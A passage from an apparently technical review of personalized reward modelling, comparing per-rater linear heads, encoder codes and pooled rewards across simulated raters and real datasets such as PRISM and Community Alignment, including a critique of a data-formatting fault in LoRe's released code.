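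### What a few known features leave out

In all of the multi-rater simulations, a few features known to the researchers completely determine what everybody wants, and the new users weigh the same features as the training raters. This makes feature prediction error measurable and guarantees that a good, small embedding exists. The assumption that features determine what people want remains common. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) still models the reward as a weighted sum of features, although it revises the set of features using a person's demonstrations and language. A real robot owner may care about something that no training rater noticed, or have a rule that a weighted sum of four features can't express.

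The simulations also make disagreement easy to learn from. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues drew each weight from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so two random raters are as likely to disagree about a pair of paths as to agree. A trunk trained on such raters quickly learns what distinguishes the paths. Real people probably agree much more often, since few want a robot to carry hot coffee over a laptop. Kim and colleagues' simulated users are more realistic in this respect, because they have no negative weights and so differ only in their priorities.

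The simulated raters also don't make the kinds of mistakes that people do. Bobu and colleagues' raters never err, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' err mainly when two options are close. Kim and colleagues add five kinds of error, but apply them randomly and in the same way to all users. A real person may misread the same sort of clip every time, and a personal head would learn that mistake as if it were a preference.

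Coverage is also good by design, because the training raters and the new users come from the same set of possible weights. None of these experiments trained on a narrow group and tested on people outside it, where the theory predicts the worst failures. Finally, the multi-head trunks were randomly initialized and had at most 1,000 answers from which to learn what matters about a path. A trunk built from a pretrained language model already represents much about the responses it compares, so the number of raters it needs could be quite different.

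## Experiments with simulated raters: language models

When the trunk is a pretrained language model, raters may only need to show which differences matter. Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated raters whose preferences they could compute exactly.

### Raters who like or dislike 13 features

The simulated raters judge answers by 13 features that a program can count. Some, such as an answer's length or its share of vowels, require no understanding of the text. Counting adverbs requires knowing grammar, and counting synonyms of words in the question requires knowing what words mean. Each rater likes (+1) or dislikes (−1) each feature, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different raters. A rater always picks the answer with the higher total. The model receives only the text and the raters' choices.

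The probability p that a rater likes any given feature sets how much the raters agree. At p = 0.5 a rater is equally likely to like or dislike each feature, and at p = 1 all raters are identical. For each experiment the researchers drew 500 new users in the same way. By default there were 60 raters, p was 0.7, and each new user gave 30 comparisons. The answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training pairs. Each time training reached a pair, a randomly chosen rater judged it, so each rater made about 3,200 comparisons.

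How well a pooled reward can do depends largely on p. The figures below assume that the feature differences between two answers point in a random direction, and that the pooled reward increases with each of the 13 features, as the average rater's reward does when p is above 0.5.

| p | Pairs on which two raters disagree | Accuracy of the pooled reward | Weight on the least covered direction, as a share of the average |
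|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 64% | 84% |
| 0.875 | 30% | 80% | 44% |
| 0.9375 | 19% | 88% | 23% |

At p = 0.7, the pooled reward that Barreto and colleagues trained was right for new users 62.6% of the time, close to the 64% in the table, so the training had not failed. In this population, the remaining 36 percentage points could be gained only with a personal reward. At p = 0.9375, only 12 points would remain.

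The last column is the coverage measure from the theorem of Park and colleagues, for a large group of raters. At the default setting, coverage is nearly perfect. That fits the result that personal heads lost almost no accuracy as disagreement grew, provided the embedding had at least 32 dimensions, while the pooled reward suffered much more. (Thirteen dimensions would be enough in principle, but training may not pack the features so tightly.)

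Accuracy on new users also rose as the number of raters went from 20 to 100. Barreto and colleagues lengthened the training in proportion, so each rater still gave about the same number of comparisons, and extra raters brought extra data. This may explain why the result differs from the grid-world experiment of Bobu and colleagues, where fifty raters produced a worse trunk than ten. It also means the experiment doesn't show how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters. Accuracy on the training raters fell, since one trunk had to fit more of them.

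The number of comparisons from the new user made a large difference.

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy with a 32-dimensional embedding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five comparisons or fewer, the new user would have been better off with the pooled reward. Accuracy rises oddly steeply between five and ten comparisons, and Barreto and colleagues don't explain why. Ten comparisons are fewer than the 32 weights in the head, so many different heads fit them perfectly, yet the one that training found was already useful. Accuracy levels off after 30 comparisons. The users make no mistakes and their tastes are linear in the 13 features, so if the trunk had captured all 13 features, accuracy should have kept rising towards 100%. Most of the remaining error therefore probably comes from the trunk.

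In another experiment, the raters and the new users had different values of p. Both models performed worse, the pooled one by far more. This experiment comes closer than any of the robot simulations to testing people unlike the training raters, but it is a mild test because even at p = 0.9375, a group of 60 raters would include about four who dislike any given feature.

The learned rewards were also good enough to choose answers. Two larger language models wrote 40 answers to each question, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest for a given user. The personal model's choice scored higher than the pooled model's under the user's true reward more often than it scored lower, and the share of cases where it scored higher grew with the number of answers to choose from.

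### A new head on a pooled trunk

These results do not show why the personal model did better. It might be enough to train an ordinary pooled reward and then fit a new last layer for each user. To test this, Barreto and colleagues froze the pooled model and replaced its last layer with a separate one for each of the 500 new users, fitted using ten comparisons per user.

| Trunk | Fitted to the new user | Accuracy |
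|---|---|---|
| Pooled | nothing | 62.6% |
| Pooled | new head | 62.9% |
| Trained with separate heads | new head | 70.5% |

The new head brought no improvement. Both trunks started from the same language model and trained on the same pairs of answers, so the difference comes from whether training kept the raters separate. The arithmetic in the Mara and Tom example predicts this result, because once their opposite choices have cancelled during the trunk's training, adding a personal head afterwards doesn't help.

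This is the most informative comparison in the paper, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect. The pooled trunk outputs 1,024 numbers, so its new head had to fit 1,024 weights from a user's ten comparisons, while the other head had to fit 32. Even if the pooled embedding contained useful directions, ten comparisons may have been too few to find them among so many. A pooled embedding compressed to 32 numbers would have been a fairer control.

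Another experiment suggests that a pooled reward model's embedding can already contain the directions on which people differ. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started from the frozen 4,096-number embedding of an existing pooled reward model. They learned only a linear map from it to a few basis rewards, keeping the raters separate, and predicted simulated users' choices well. The simulated users were themselves built from reward models, which makes it more likely that a reward model's embedding contains the features that determine their choices. Even so, the result suggests that separating raters can both teach the trunk new features and pick out, from thousands of existing directions, the few on which people differ.

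Barreto and colleagues also tried other designs with ten comparisons per user. In one, based on Park and colleagues' experiments, they trained a small neural network, shared by the new users, on top of a frozen language model. Its accuracy was 55% at best, below that of the pooled reward, probably because it had too many parameters for so little data. They also prompted two chatbots from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with a user's ten comparisons and had them predict the next choice. Both performed at about chance. Their predictions seem to have depended on general answer quality, which has little to do with vowels or adverbs, rather than on the examples. When the user cared only about helpfulness, Gemini was right 63% of the time without any examples and 62% with ten. Newer models may make better use of the examples.

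### Reward models in place of people

To simulate raters with more realistic preferences, Barreto and colleagues used published reward models, each trained on the judgements of many real people. There were eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM, a dataset with eight chatbots' answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. Each reward model in turn was the new user and supplied 50 comparisons, while the others served as training raters. In most cases, personal heads either matched or clearly beat both the pooled reward and the pooled trunk with a new head.

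Published reward models mostly agree with each other, so the researchers first removed every pair with two or fewer dissenters. With eight raters, only 5–3 and 4–4 splits remain. When each rater is left out in turn, a pooled reward that follows the majority of the other seven is right for five of the eight left-out raters on a 5–3 pair. On a 4–4 pair it is wrong for all eight, because removing one rater leaves the other side ahead. Its average accuracy therefore can't exceed 62.5%, however well it has learned. The test shows that personal heads can help where reward models disagree, but it doesn't reflect how rarely they disagree.

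Bose and colleagues built each simulated user by mixing the same ten PersonalLLM reward models. Each user has ten non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten scores. LoRe represents people in the same form, but it learns a small set of basis rewards to mix. To serve both Mara, who likes a feature, and Tom, who dislikes it, LoRe needs one basis reward that favors the feature and another that penalizes it. The restriction on the weights limits LoRe little in general, since d + 1 basis rewards can reproduce the rankings of every linear head on d features. It also caps the size of a new user's weights.

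The training loss averages over each person's comparisons, so people who made many don't dominate the basis. In the simulation, 1,000 users gave 45 comparisons each, and 1,000 new users gave nine each. A parameter α controls how evenly a user's weights spread over the ten reward models. The table gives average accuracy over both groups. Its second column is the inverse of the expected sum of squared weights, a standard measure of how many components matter in a mixture.

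| α | Reward models that matter to a typical user | Pooled reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 93.2% | 96.0% |

Even the users in the last row, whom the paper describes as near uniform, mostly follow one or two reward models. In the first row almost every user follows exactly one, so the 1,000 training users amount to about ten types of person, with some 4,500 comparisons for each. Learning ten rewards from that much data is far easier than learning the tastes of 1,000 individuals. The comparisons are also easy, because each user sees only the highest- and lowest-scored of the eight answers. These easy comparisons are presumably why a pooled reward can be right 86% of the time even though the users follow ten different models between them.

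In the first row, LoRe still made less than half as many errors as the pooled reward, with only nine comparisons from each new user. Its advantage is much less certain with real raters, since *One Adapts to Any* reports that LoRe did slightly worse than a pooled reward on one dataset and slightly better on another.

### A code in place of a head

The main alternative to personal heads is to share the whole network and give it a description of the person as an extra input. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a second network, the encoder, to summarise several comparisons from one person as a short list of numbers, z. The reward network takes the answer y and z as input and outputs the reward r(y, z).

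The encoder outputs a normal distribution over codes, which is wide when the comparisons leave the person's tastes unclear. Training draws a code z from this distribution q and maximises, on average,

log σ( r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z) ) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favors codes that help predict the person's choices. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from a prior distribution that is the same for everyone, so the second term penalizes every bit of information the code carries about the person. If that penalty exceeds the improvement in prediction that a few comparisons allow, the encoder gives everyone the same code and the model becomes a pooled reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* mentions this failure, called posterior collapse, as a weakness of the method when feedback is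 sparse.

The encoder produces a new user's code in a single pass, with no fitting. The code can also change the reward in ways that a weighted sum can't. But how the encoder maps comparisons to codes is fixed after training. Bose and colleagues found that further comparisons from a new user hardly changed the codes, so accuracy hardly improved, whereas LoRe kept improving.

Poddar and colleagues also found that rewards for different codes had very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for all of them. They replaced each reward with the average chance that the person would prefer that state to the others in the data. This is the Borda count again, but calculated for one person at a time, and it puts everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

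In one of their robot simulations, some users wanted the robot to go to one place in a maze and others to another. The pooled reward averaged the two goals, and the policy trained on it went somewhere that suited neither group. The Borda count predicts this result in an open space, because both groups prefer positions between the goals to outlying ones, while their preferences among the positions in between cancel out. When one group was larger, the pooled reward favored only the majority's goal. With codes, the robot reached each user's own goal almost as often as a robot that was told the goal. Choosing the most informative questions halved the number of comparisons it needed.

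The language model experiments include two main tests. In the first, two simulated users rank four kinds of pet. They agree on the best and the worst but disagree about the middle two. The reward model was built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On pairs where the users disagree, it was right 63.3% of the time when pooled and 100% with codes. On the full dataset, which includes the pairs where they agree, the pooled model was already right 94.9% of the time, so the improvement is 5 points instead of 37.

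The second test uses UltraFeedback's quality scores to simulate two users, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest one. The pooled reward scored 49.8% and the model with codes 74.7%. Filtering again determines the pooled score in advance. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the users agreed, so any pooled reward is right for exactly one user on each remaining pair and must average 50% if both count equally. The code only has to distinguish two known types, and one clear comparison could be enough for that. With four types, one for each quality score, the model with codes fell to 61.5%, against 53.5% for the pooled reward. Barreto and colleagues' linear heads reached 61.6% on the four-type task under a slightly different protocol, so the simpler design did as well there.

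### Getting more from a few comparisons

A linear head with unconstrained weights did worse than a pooled reward when the new user gave five comparisons. Several methods keep the linear head and try to fit it from less data.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, choose the questions. After each answer they work out which weight vectors are still plausible, then look for the pair of answers on which those vectors disagree most. If x is the difference between the two embeddings, this means making

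√( xᵀ H⁻¹ x )

as large as possible, where H adds up what the earlier answers revealed about each direction. The measure is large when x points in a direction that earlier questions have hardly tested. A language model then writes two answers that differ in roughly that direction. With 15 questions chosen this way, the reward was as accurate as with more than 40 random ones.

The trunk is hard to train because it and the heads are multiplied together, which gives the loss many local minima. Runs from different random starting points gave quite different results. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore arrange the comparisons in a matrix with a row for each rater and a column for each pair, and start training from the directions that explain most of the variation in it. They also penalise large weights so that the scale can't drift between trunk and heads. Both steps made the results more stable.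 The method needs many raters to judge the same pairs, but they seldom do in existing datasets of real comparisons.

The researchers simulated raters with a language model that played personas. They defined seven attributes, each with two opposite traits, such as preferring long or short answers. Each persona has two traits from different attributes, which gives 84 personas. With five comparisons from a new user, their method scored 77%, about the same as Poddar and colleagues' codes at 78%. With 20 comparisons it reached 85%, while the codes reached only 80%. The codes' small gain supports Bose and colleagues' finding that an encoder makes little use of extra comparisons. The paper's text describes these figures as a measure of how well the reward predicts choices, but the caption calls them win rates of the resulting answers.

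*One Adapts to Any* changes the starting point of the fit instead of the questions. For each training user, the method takes one gradient step from a common set of weights, using a tenth of that user's comparisons. It then measures the loss on the other nine tenths and adjusts both the common weights and the base rewards to reduce it. A new user with very few comparisons ends up with weights close to the common ones, so her reward stays close to one that suits people in general. This should help her avoid the poor results of fitting a head from scratch on three or five comparisons. The method uses only two base rewards, so there are few weights to fit.

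Training also gives more weight to users whose choices the model still predicts badly after their gradient step. It multiplies each user's loss by σ((loss − τ)/γ), where τ is the median loss in the batch and γ sets how sharply the weight rises around τ. A user can have a high loss because her tastes are unusual or because she answers carelessly, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. A simulation could, but the paper tests the method only on real comparisons, where nobody knows the users' true preference weights.

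*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* combines codes with linear weights. An encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution and merges a person's distributions, giving more weight to the narrow ones. The person's weight on each basis reward depends on how close the merged distribution is to the basis reward's own distribution. The method then makes a less confident prediction when the basis rewards that matter to the person give different results. If she puts half her weight on a basis reward that scores A 3 points above B and half on one that scores B 1 point above A, the mean difference is 1 and the variance is 4. The predicted chance of her choosing A is then σ(1/√(1 + 4π/8)) = 65%, compared with 73% from an ordinary linear head. The paper reports better accuracy than all the earlier methods on the PersonalLLM simulation and two real datasets. But the method lowers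 its confidence just as much for a person who firmly and equally values two things as for one whose tastes are still unclear.

### Sixty raters in three groups

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters with conflicting style preferences. Twenty preferred concise answers, 20 preferred detailed ones and 20 preferred technical ones. They collected 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, then tested a pooled reward against a method that sorts raters into three clusters and trains a separate reward for each.

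| Group | Pooled reward | One reward per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The overall gain of 21 points is large. The paper's explanation, that a majority dominates the pooled reward, doesn't fit the design. It calls group 1 the majority and the others minorities, but each group has 20 raters. With three equal groups whose preferences are incompatible, a pooled reward has little to learn, so it should perform at about chance. It scored 46.9%, which is within one standard error of 50% on a test set of about 240 comparisons from a quarter of the raters.

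Gopinadh and colleagues stress that the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. With about 80 test comparisons per group, each gap has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so the narrowing could easily be due to chance. Group 1 also went from best served to worst served.

The size of the overall gain is also uncertain because the method may have assigned test raters to clusters using the same choices that the reward then had to predict. It assigns a rater to a cluster by averaging the answers that the rater preferred, and the paper describes no separate comparisons for placing the test raters. If the choices were reused, the reported accuracy is too high. The experiment fairly illustrates the theory's prediction that a pooled reward fails when opposed groups are equal in size, but it provides little evidence about cases where one group is a majority.

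### What the construction of the raters builds in

Every one of these simulations has to decide where disagreement comes from.

| Simulation | What determines a rater's choices | Distinct kinds of rater | Where the disagreement comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | likes and dislikes for 13 features | 8,192 | independent random tastes |
| Barreto and colleagues, leave-one-out | one published reward model | 8 or 10 | removal of pairs with two or fewer dissenters |
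| Bose and colleagues | a mixture of ten reward models | about 10 at α = 0.001 | most users follow a single model |
| Poddar and colleagues, quality scores | one of two or four scores | 2 or 4 | removal of pairs on which all agree |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | two traits played by a language model | 84 | traits in opposite pairs |
| Gopinadh and colleagues | one of three styles | 3 | incompatible styles |

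As in the robot tasks, raters built from random weights or mixtures have rewards that are linear in a few quantities by construction, and a single quality score is an even simpler case. Good results with these raters therefore can't show that people's tastes have this structure. Personas are a little less circular, since no formula forces a language model to add up its two traits. But the instructions name the traits, and the model probably follows them more closely than a person follows a taste she has never put into words. The left-out reward models are the hardest test of the linear structure, because nothing guarantees that one of them is a weighted sum of the others.

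Like the robot simulations, these understate how much people agree. Barreto and colleagues chose features that are neither good nor bad, so their raters share no notion of quality except what p supplies. Two of the other simulations remove the pairs on which raters agree. Only the pets experiment reports results both with and without the filter, which indicates how much filtering can enlarge the apparent benefit.

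The simulated raters used by Barreto and colleagues and by Bose and colleagues also make no mistakes. In the 13-feature experiment, each rater gives 3,200 comparisons, far more than most people would. In PRISM, a large collection of real people's conversations with chatbots, participants have fewer than six conversations each on average, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization*.

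Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a trunk learned from simulated raters also works for real people. They kept the base rewards learned from the 84 personas and recruited 28 volunteers, fitting a head for each from 15 comparisons between pairs of answers. Each volunteer then compared 15 further pairs, choosing between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to the volunteer's fitted reward. The volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), so features learned from role-play can be useful for real people. However, the experiment didn't compare these answers with ones adapted to a pooled reward, so some of the 67% may come from changes that nearly all the volunteers would have liked.

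## Data from real raters: whether personal heads predict better than one shared reward

Researchers gave the simulated raters strong, stable tastes and measured how well a model recovered them. With real people, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers can only check whether a rater's own head predicts that rater's held-out choices better than a pooled reward does. So far, personal heads mostly haven't predicted these choices better.

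### Two datasets that record who chose

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored several models' replies, and researchers turn these scores into comparisons, often by pairing the highest-scored reply with the lowest. Each person provides only a few comparisons, and two people almost never judged the same pair because they had separate conversations.

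Community Alignment is a larger dataset, with about 15,000 participants in five countries. Participants chose from sets of answers that a language model generated to differ from each other, because ordinary samples from a model tend to be much alike. Some participants made enough choices to yield hundreds of comparisons each.

### A population part and a personal part

The most careful test on these two datasets is *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. It writes rater h's reward as

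r_h(y) = φ(y) · (w̄ + δ_h), where φ(y) = Vᵀe(y)

Here e(y) is a list of 4,096 numbers that Skywork, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, computes for each answer. Skywork stays frozen, and a learned matrix V compresses its output to K numbers. All raters share the weights w̄, and δ_h is rater h's personal deviation. Training penalises the squared lengths of Vw̄ and Vδ_h, with a separate strength for each. Both products, and therefore the penalty, stay the same however training arranges the embedding's dimensions.

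The researchers sampled 200 raters from Community Alignment who had each made at least 50 comparisons in English. The median rater had made 225. They held out a fifth of the conversation turns for tuning and another fifth for the final test, which contained 9,010 comparisons. They also used data from 1,029 people in PRISM, with about 15 comparisons each.

Skywork's own score predicted 64.0% of the test choices in Community Alignment, and the trained model predicted about 67%. To see how much of the gain was personal, the researchers set every δ_h to zero. The personal part had changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points (±0.19), so the whole three-point gain came from the weights everyone shared.

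A heavy penalty could have produced this result by shrinking the personal parts to nothing, so the researchers varied its strength from 16 down to 0. Even with no penalty, the personal part contributed −0.0012 (± 0.0024). Using only the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250, made no difference. On both datasets, a rater's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another rater picked at random.

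The error bars include variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of test comparisons. If the personal parts changed the prediction for 5% of the 9,010 test comparisons, sampling alone would give the difference a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. A true gain of up to about half a percentage point would therefore be consistent with the data.

The researchers also trained the model on 140 of the raters, froze V and w̄, and fitted only δ for each of the other 60.

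| Comparisons from the new user | Population weights only | With a fitted personal part | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never beat giving the new user the population's weights. More comparisons reduced the harm, presumably by making the personal part less noisy.

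### Whether the method could have found personal tastes

The null result for real people would mean little if the method couldn't detect personal tastes, so the researchers tested it on 60 artificial raters, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. All the raters judged answers from the same pool of 1,200, and they disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. On one split of the data, a single shared direction predicted 52.2% of held-out choices, while the raters' own directions predicted 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, a rater's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting their choices than another rater's direction, compared with a difference of about zero for real people.

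This control also showed a limit of LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues. LoRe's weights can't be negative, so if the embedding is a single number (K = 1), Mara and Tom get the same ranking even though they prefer opposite answers. With K = 1, LoRe predicted 50.9% of the artificial raters' choices, about chance, while the method with signed weights predicted 89.0%. LoRe reached 88.8% with K = 2, because it could then learn one direction and its opposite and mix them.

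The 89.0% accuracy also shows that the planted disagreement was simple. With K = 1, raters can differ only in whether they follow one direction or its reverse, and in how strongly. If a model this limited reaches that accuracy, most of the disagreement among the 60 raters lay along a single direction.

In the other control, the researchers planted a preference in PRISM's own embeddings. They divided people into two groups with opposite tastes along a chosen direction, and shifted the difference between each pair's embeddings along that direction by half the median length of these differences. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so 15 comparisons can be enough, but the planted signal was very large. A vector with 4,096 entries typically has a component of about 1/64 of its length in a random direction, so the shift was roughly 32 times the normal component. The other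 shift they report was eight times as large as this one.

The two controls therefore show that the method would have detected sharply opposed groups of raters, but the researchers acknowledge that it might miss milder differences. Both controls also define the raters' tastes as directions in Skywork's embedding, so neither tests what happens when the embedding leaves out something people care about.

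### The fault in LoRe's released code

LoRe's results on PRISM had been among the best evidence that personal weights help with real people. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a pooled reward, using only about four comparisons per person. *Reward Basis Decomposition* ran LoRe's released code and found that the preprocessing saved the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer reached the language model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred answer by its lack of brackets in both the training and test data.

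With this fault, held-out accuracy was about 98%. Once both answers had the same format, it fell to about 59%, the same as Skywork's own score. The researchers also corrected an error in LoRe's optional penalty for rewards that differ from those of the original reward model. The code had used a column from an internal layer instead of that model's reward direction.

The fault doesn't fully account for the published figures. Brackets around every rejected answer would have helped a pooled reward just as much, yet the published pooled accuracy was only 62.5%. But Bose and colleagues told the researchers privately that the preprocessing had affected their results. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, had already described a known issue: the released code did not reproduce the PRISM results because of errors in preparing the data.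 The published gain of 8.5 points therefore can't count as evidence until somebody reproduces it.

Two other papers tested LoRe on PRISM, and neither reports an accuracy near the 98% or so that the same preprocessing should produce. Rezk and colleagues prepared the PRISM data themselves and got 56.5% and 60.3% from two versions of LoRe. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports 60.0%.

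### Six methods against a pooled reward

Rezk and colleagues compared six kinds of personalization on the same data. On PRISM, four of them and a simple baseline can be compared directly with a pooled reward. They trained on 1,232 people with an average of 22 comparisons each, then adapted to 139 new users with about 15 each. The trunk was a trainable language model with half a billion parameters. Their main results use one test comparison per new user, so the pooled reward's accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. An appendix gives accuracy on all the new users' test comparisons.

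| Method | One comparison per new user | All test comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| Linear heads, after Rezk and colleagues' changes to the method of Shenfeld and colleagues | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL, which places each person at an ideal point | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| LoRe, training weights and trunk in turn | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| Codes from an encoder, as in Poddar and colleagues | 68.4% | 60.3% |
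| LoRe, training both together | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| A small network for each person | 52.8% | 49.7% |

No personal method beat the pooled reward, but the best of them was less than two points behind on the full test. The design of the pooled reward made a bigger difference, since a second version, which averages the reward over all the words of an answer, reached only 59.2%. So the table gives no support for personal heads on PRISM, and only weak evidence that a well-tuned personal head would do harm.

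The same methods found differences between raters when those differences were obvious. In one version of TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, preferences divide into two styles. On this version, PAL reached 87.0% and LoRe 82.6%, compared with 73.7% for the pooled reward. It had only ten training raters, with about 2,100 comparisons each. This population is more like the simulated ones than like PRISM's.

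Rezk and colleagues also examined the gains that Shenfeld and colleagues reported on PRISM. Shenfeld and colleagues' method needs many judgements of the same pairs, so they had GPT-4o-mini simulate the participants' judgements from descriptions of them. The resulting dataset has 1,809 pairs with 50 simulated judgements each. The reported gains therefore belong with the evidence from simulated raters.

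A third dataset tests how the rewards affect the text a model writes. Rezk and colleagues took researchers' abstracts and titles, and treated each author's own title as preferred to the title of a similar paper. The pooled reward and one version of LoRe both predicted 85.0% of these choices. This is weak evidence about taste, since a title can win simply by fitting its abstract. They also compared generated titles with the authors' own. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the pooled reward and the weaker version of LoRe produced titles with almost the same word overlap with the originals, 45.96 and 45.97 on a scale of 100, although their accuracies were nearly 20 points apart. Putting similar examples of the author's preferences into the prompt, with no reward model, raised the overlap to 48.9. A personal head that predicts choices better may therefore still not improve the answers a user gets.

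### Small gains, and where they might come from

Some studies do report gains with real raters. Bose and colleagues trained on TL;DR comparisons from 20 annotators, then adapted to 20 others using 50 comparisons each. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* repeated this test with its own method, which infers a distribution over each person's weights. It also used PRISM, with 623 raters for training and 623 new ones.

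| Data | Study | Pooled reward | LoRe | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training rater | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 65.6% | |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training rater | Bose and colleagues | 63.7% | 66.5% | |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training rater | *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* | 59.5% | 61.3% | |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training rater | *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
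| PRISM | *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

The known fault in LoRe's code concerns PRISM, so the TL;DR figures may be sound. But LoRe's advantage shrinks in both studies as raters provide more data, from 5.6 points to 2.8 in one and from 1.8 to 0.8 in the other. If the advantage came from learning individual tastes, it should grow, because more comparisons make personal weights more accurate. LoRe may instead help by limiting overfitting, which is worst when data are scarce.

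The variational method's gain on PRISM raises a similar doubt. The pooled reward picked the preferred answer 60% of the time, but its cross-entropy loss was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 a model would get by assigning 50% to each answer. This suggests that the pooled reward was badly overconfident. The variational method is designed to make less confident predictions, and its loss was 0.635. When the researchers kept its personal weights but trained them with the ordinary loss, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the pooled reward's 60%.

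Much of the 1.7-point gain may therefore come from better regularization. A simple test would be to give the trained model another person's comparisons in place of the user's own. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain would not come from learning that user's preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition* reports a test of this kind, in which the personal advantage was about zero.

### Answers written to suit one person

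For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs of answers in which the right choice would depend on who was asking, instead of collecting ratings. They started from 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that the asker wanted covered. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. Five annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5. Across the three subject areas, the answers that covered the personal points averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 on those points, and the answers that avoided them averaged between 1.44 and 1.49.

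Gemini-3-Flash itself did best among the reward models and chatbots that Ma and colleagues tested, choosing correctly 72% to 76% of the time. An accuracy of 76% is high for models that by default received no information about the user, although Ma and colleagues present the result as evidence that current models struggle with personalization. They attribute the accuracy to overlap between personal wishes and general ones. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, with average helpfulness between 4.30 and 4.55, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred ones.

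Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned several personalized reward models on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. They used a collection whose makers had filtered it for questions suited to personalization.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, fine-tuned | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| Codes from an encoder | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
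| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Skywork (8 billion parameters), not fine-tuned | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |

The codes beat the pooled reward by up to ten points. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to alter the personalized methods to run them. If these models also received no user profile, their advantage can't come from information about the user. Skywork, which had no personalized training, did even better in two of the three areas and about as well in the third.

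Adding a user's past questions to the prompt generally made reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn this history into a list of likely wishes mostly reversed the harm, and often made the reward models more accurate than they were without the history. With the true list, they were nearly perfectly accurate. So people do want different things from an answer, but here their wishes are specific to each question. A head with fixed weights gives each quality the same importance for every question, so it may miss these wishes.

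### Explaining the null result

Too few comparisons per person could hide real differences, and a rough calculation shows how large those differences could be. The calculation assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that shared preferences alone predict about two thirds of them. It also assumes that personal tastes spread evenly over eight dimensions, all of which the trunk represents, and that the fit shrinks the personal weights by the ideal amount. The strength of personal tastes is how much they vary the reward difference between two answers, relative to how much shared preferences do. In the table, 135 is the number of training comparisons for the median Community Alignment rater.

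| Strength of personal tastes | Pairs on which a person's true ranking reverses the shared one | Gain if tastes were known exactly | Gain with 135 comparisons | Gain with 15 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 0.6 points | 0.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 0.5 | 15% | 2.2 points | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 1 | 25% | 7.3 points | 5.6 points | 2.1 points |

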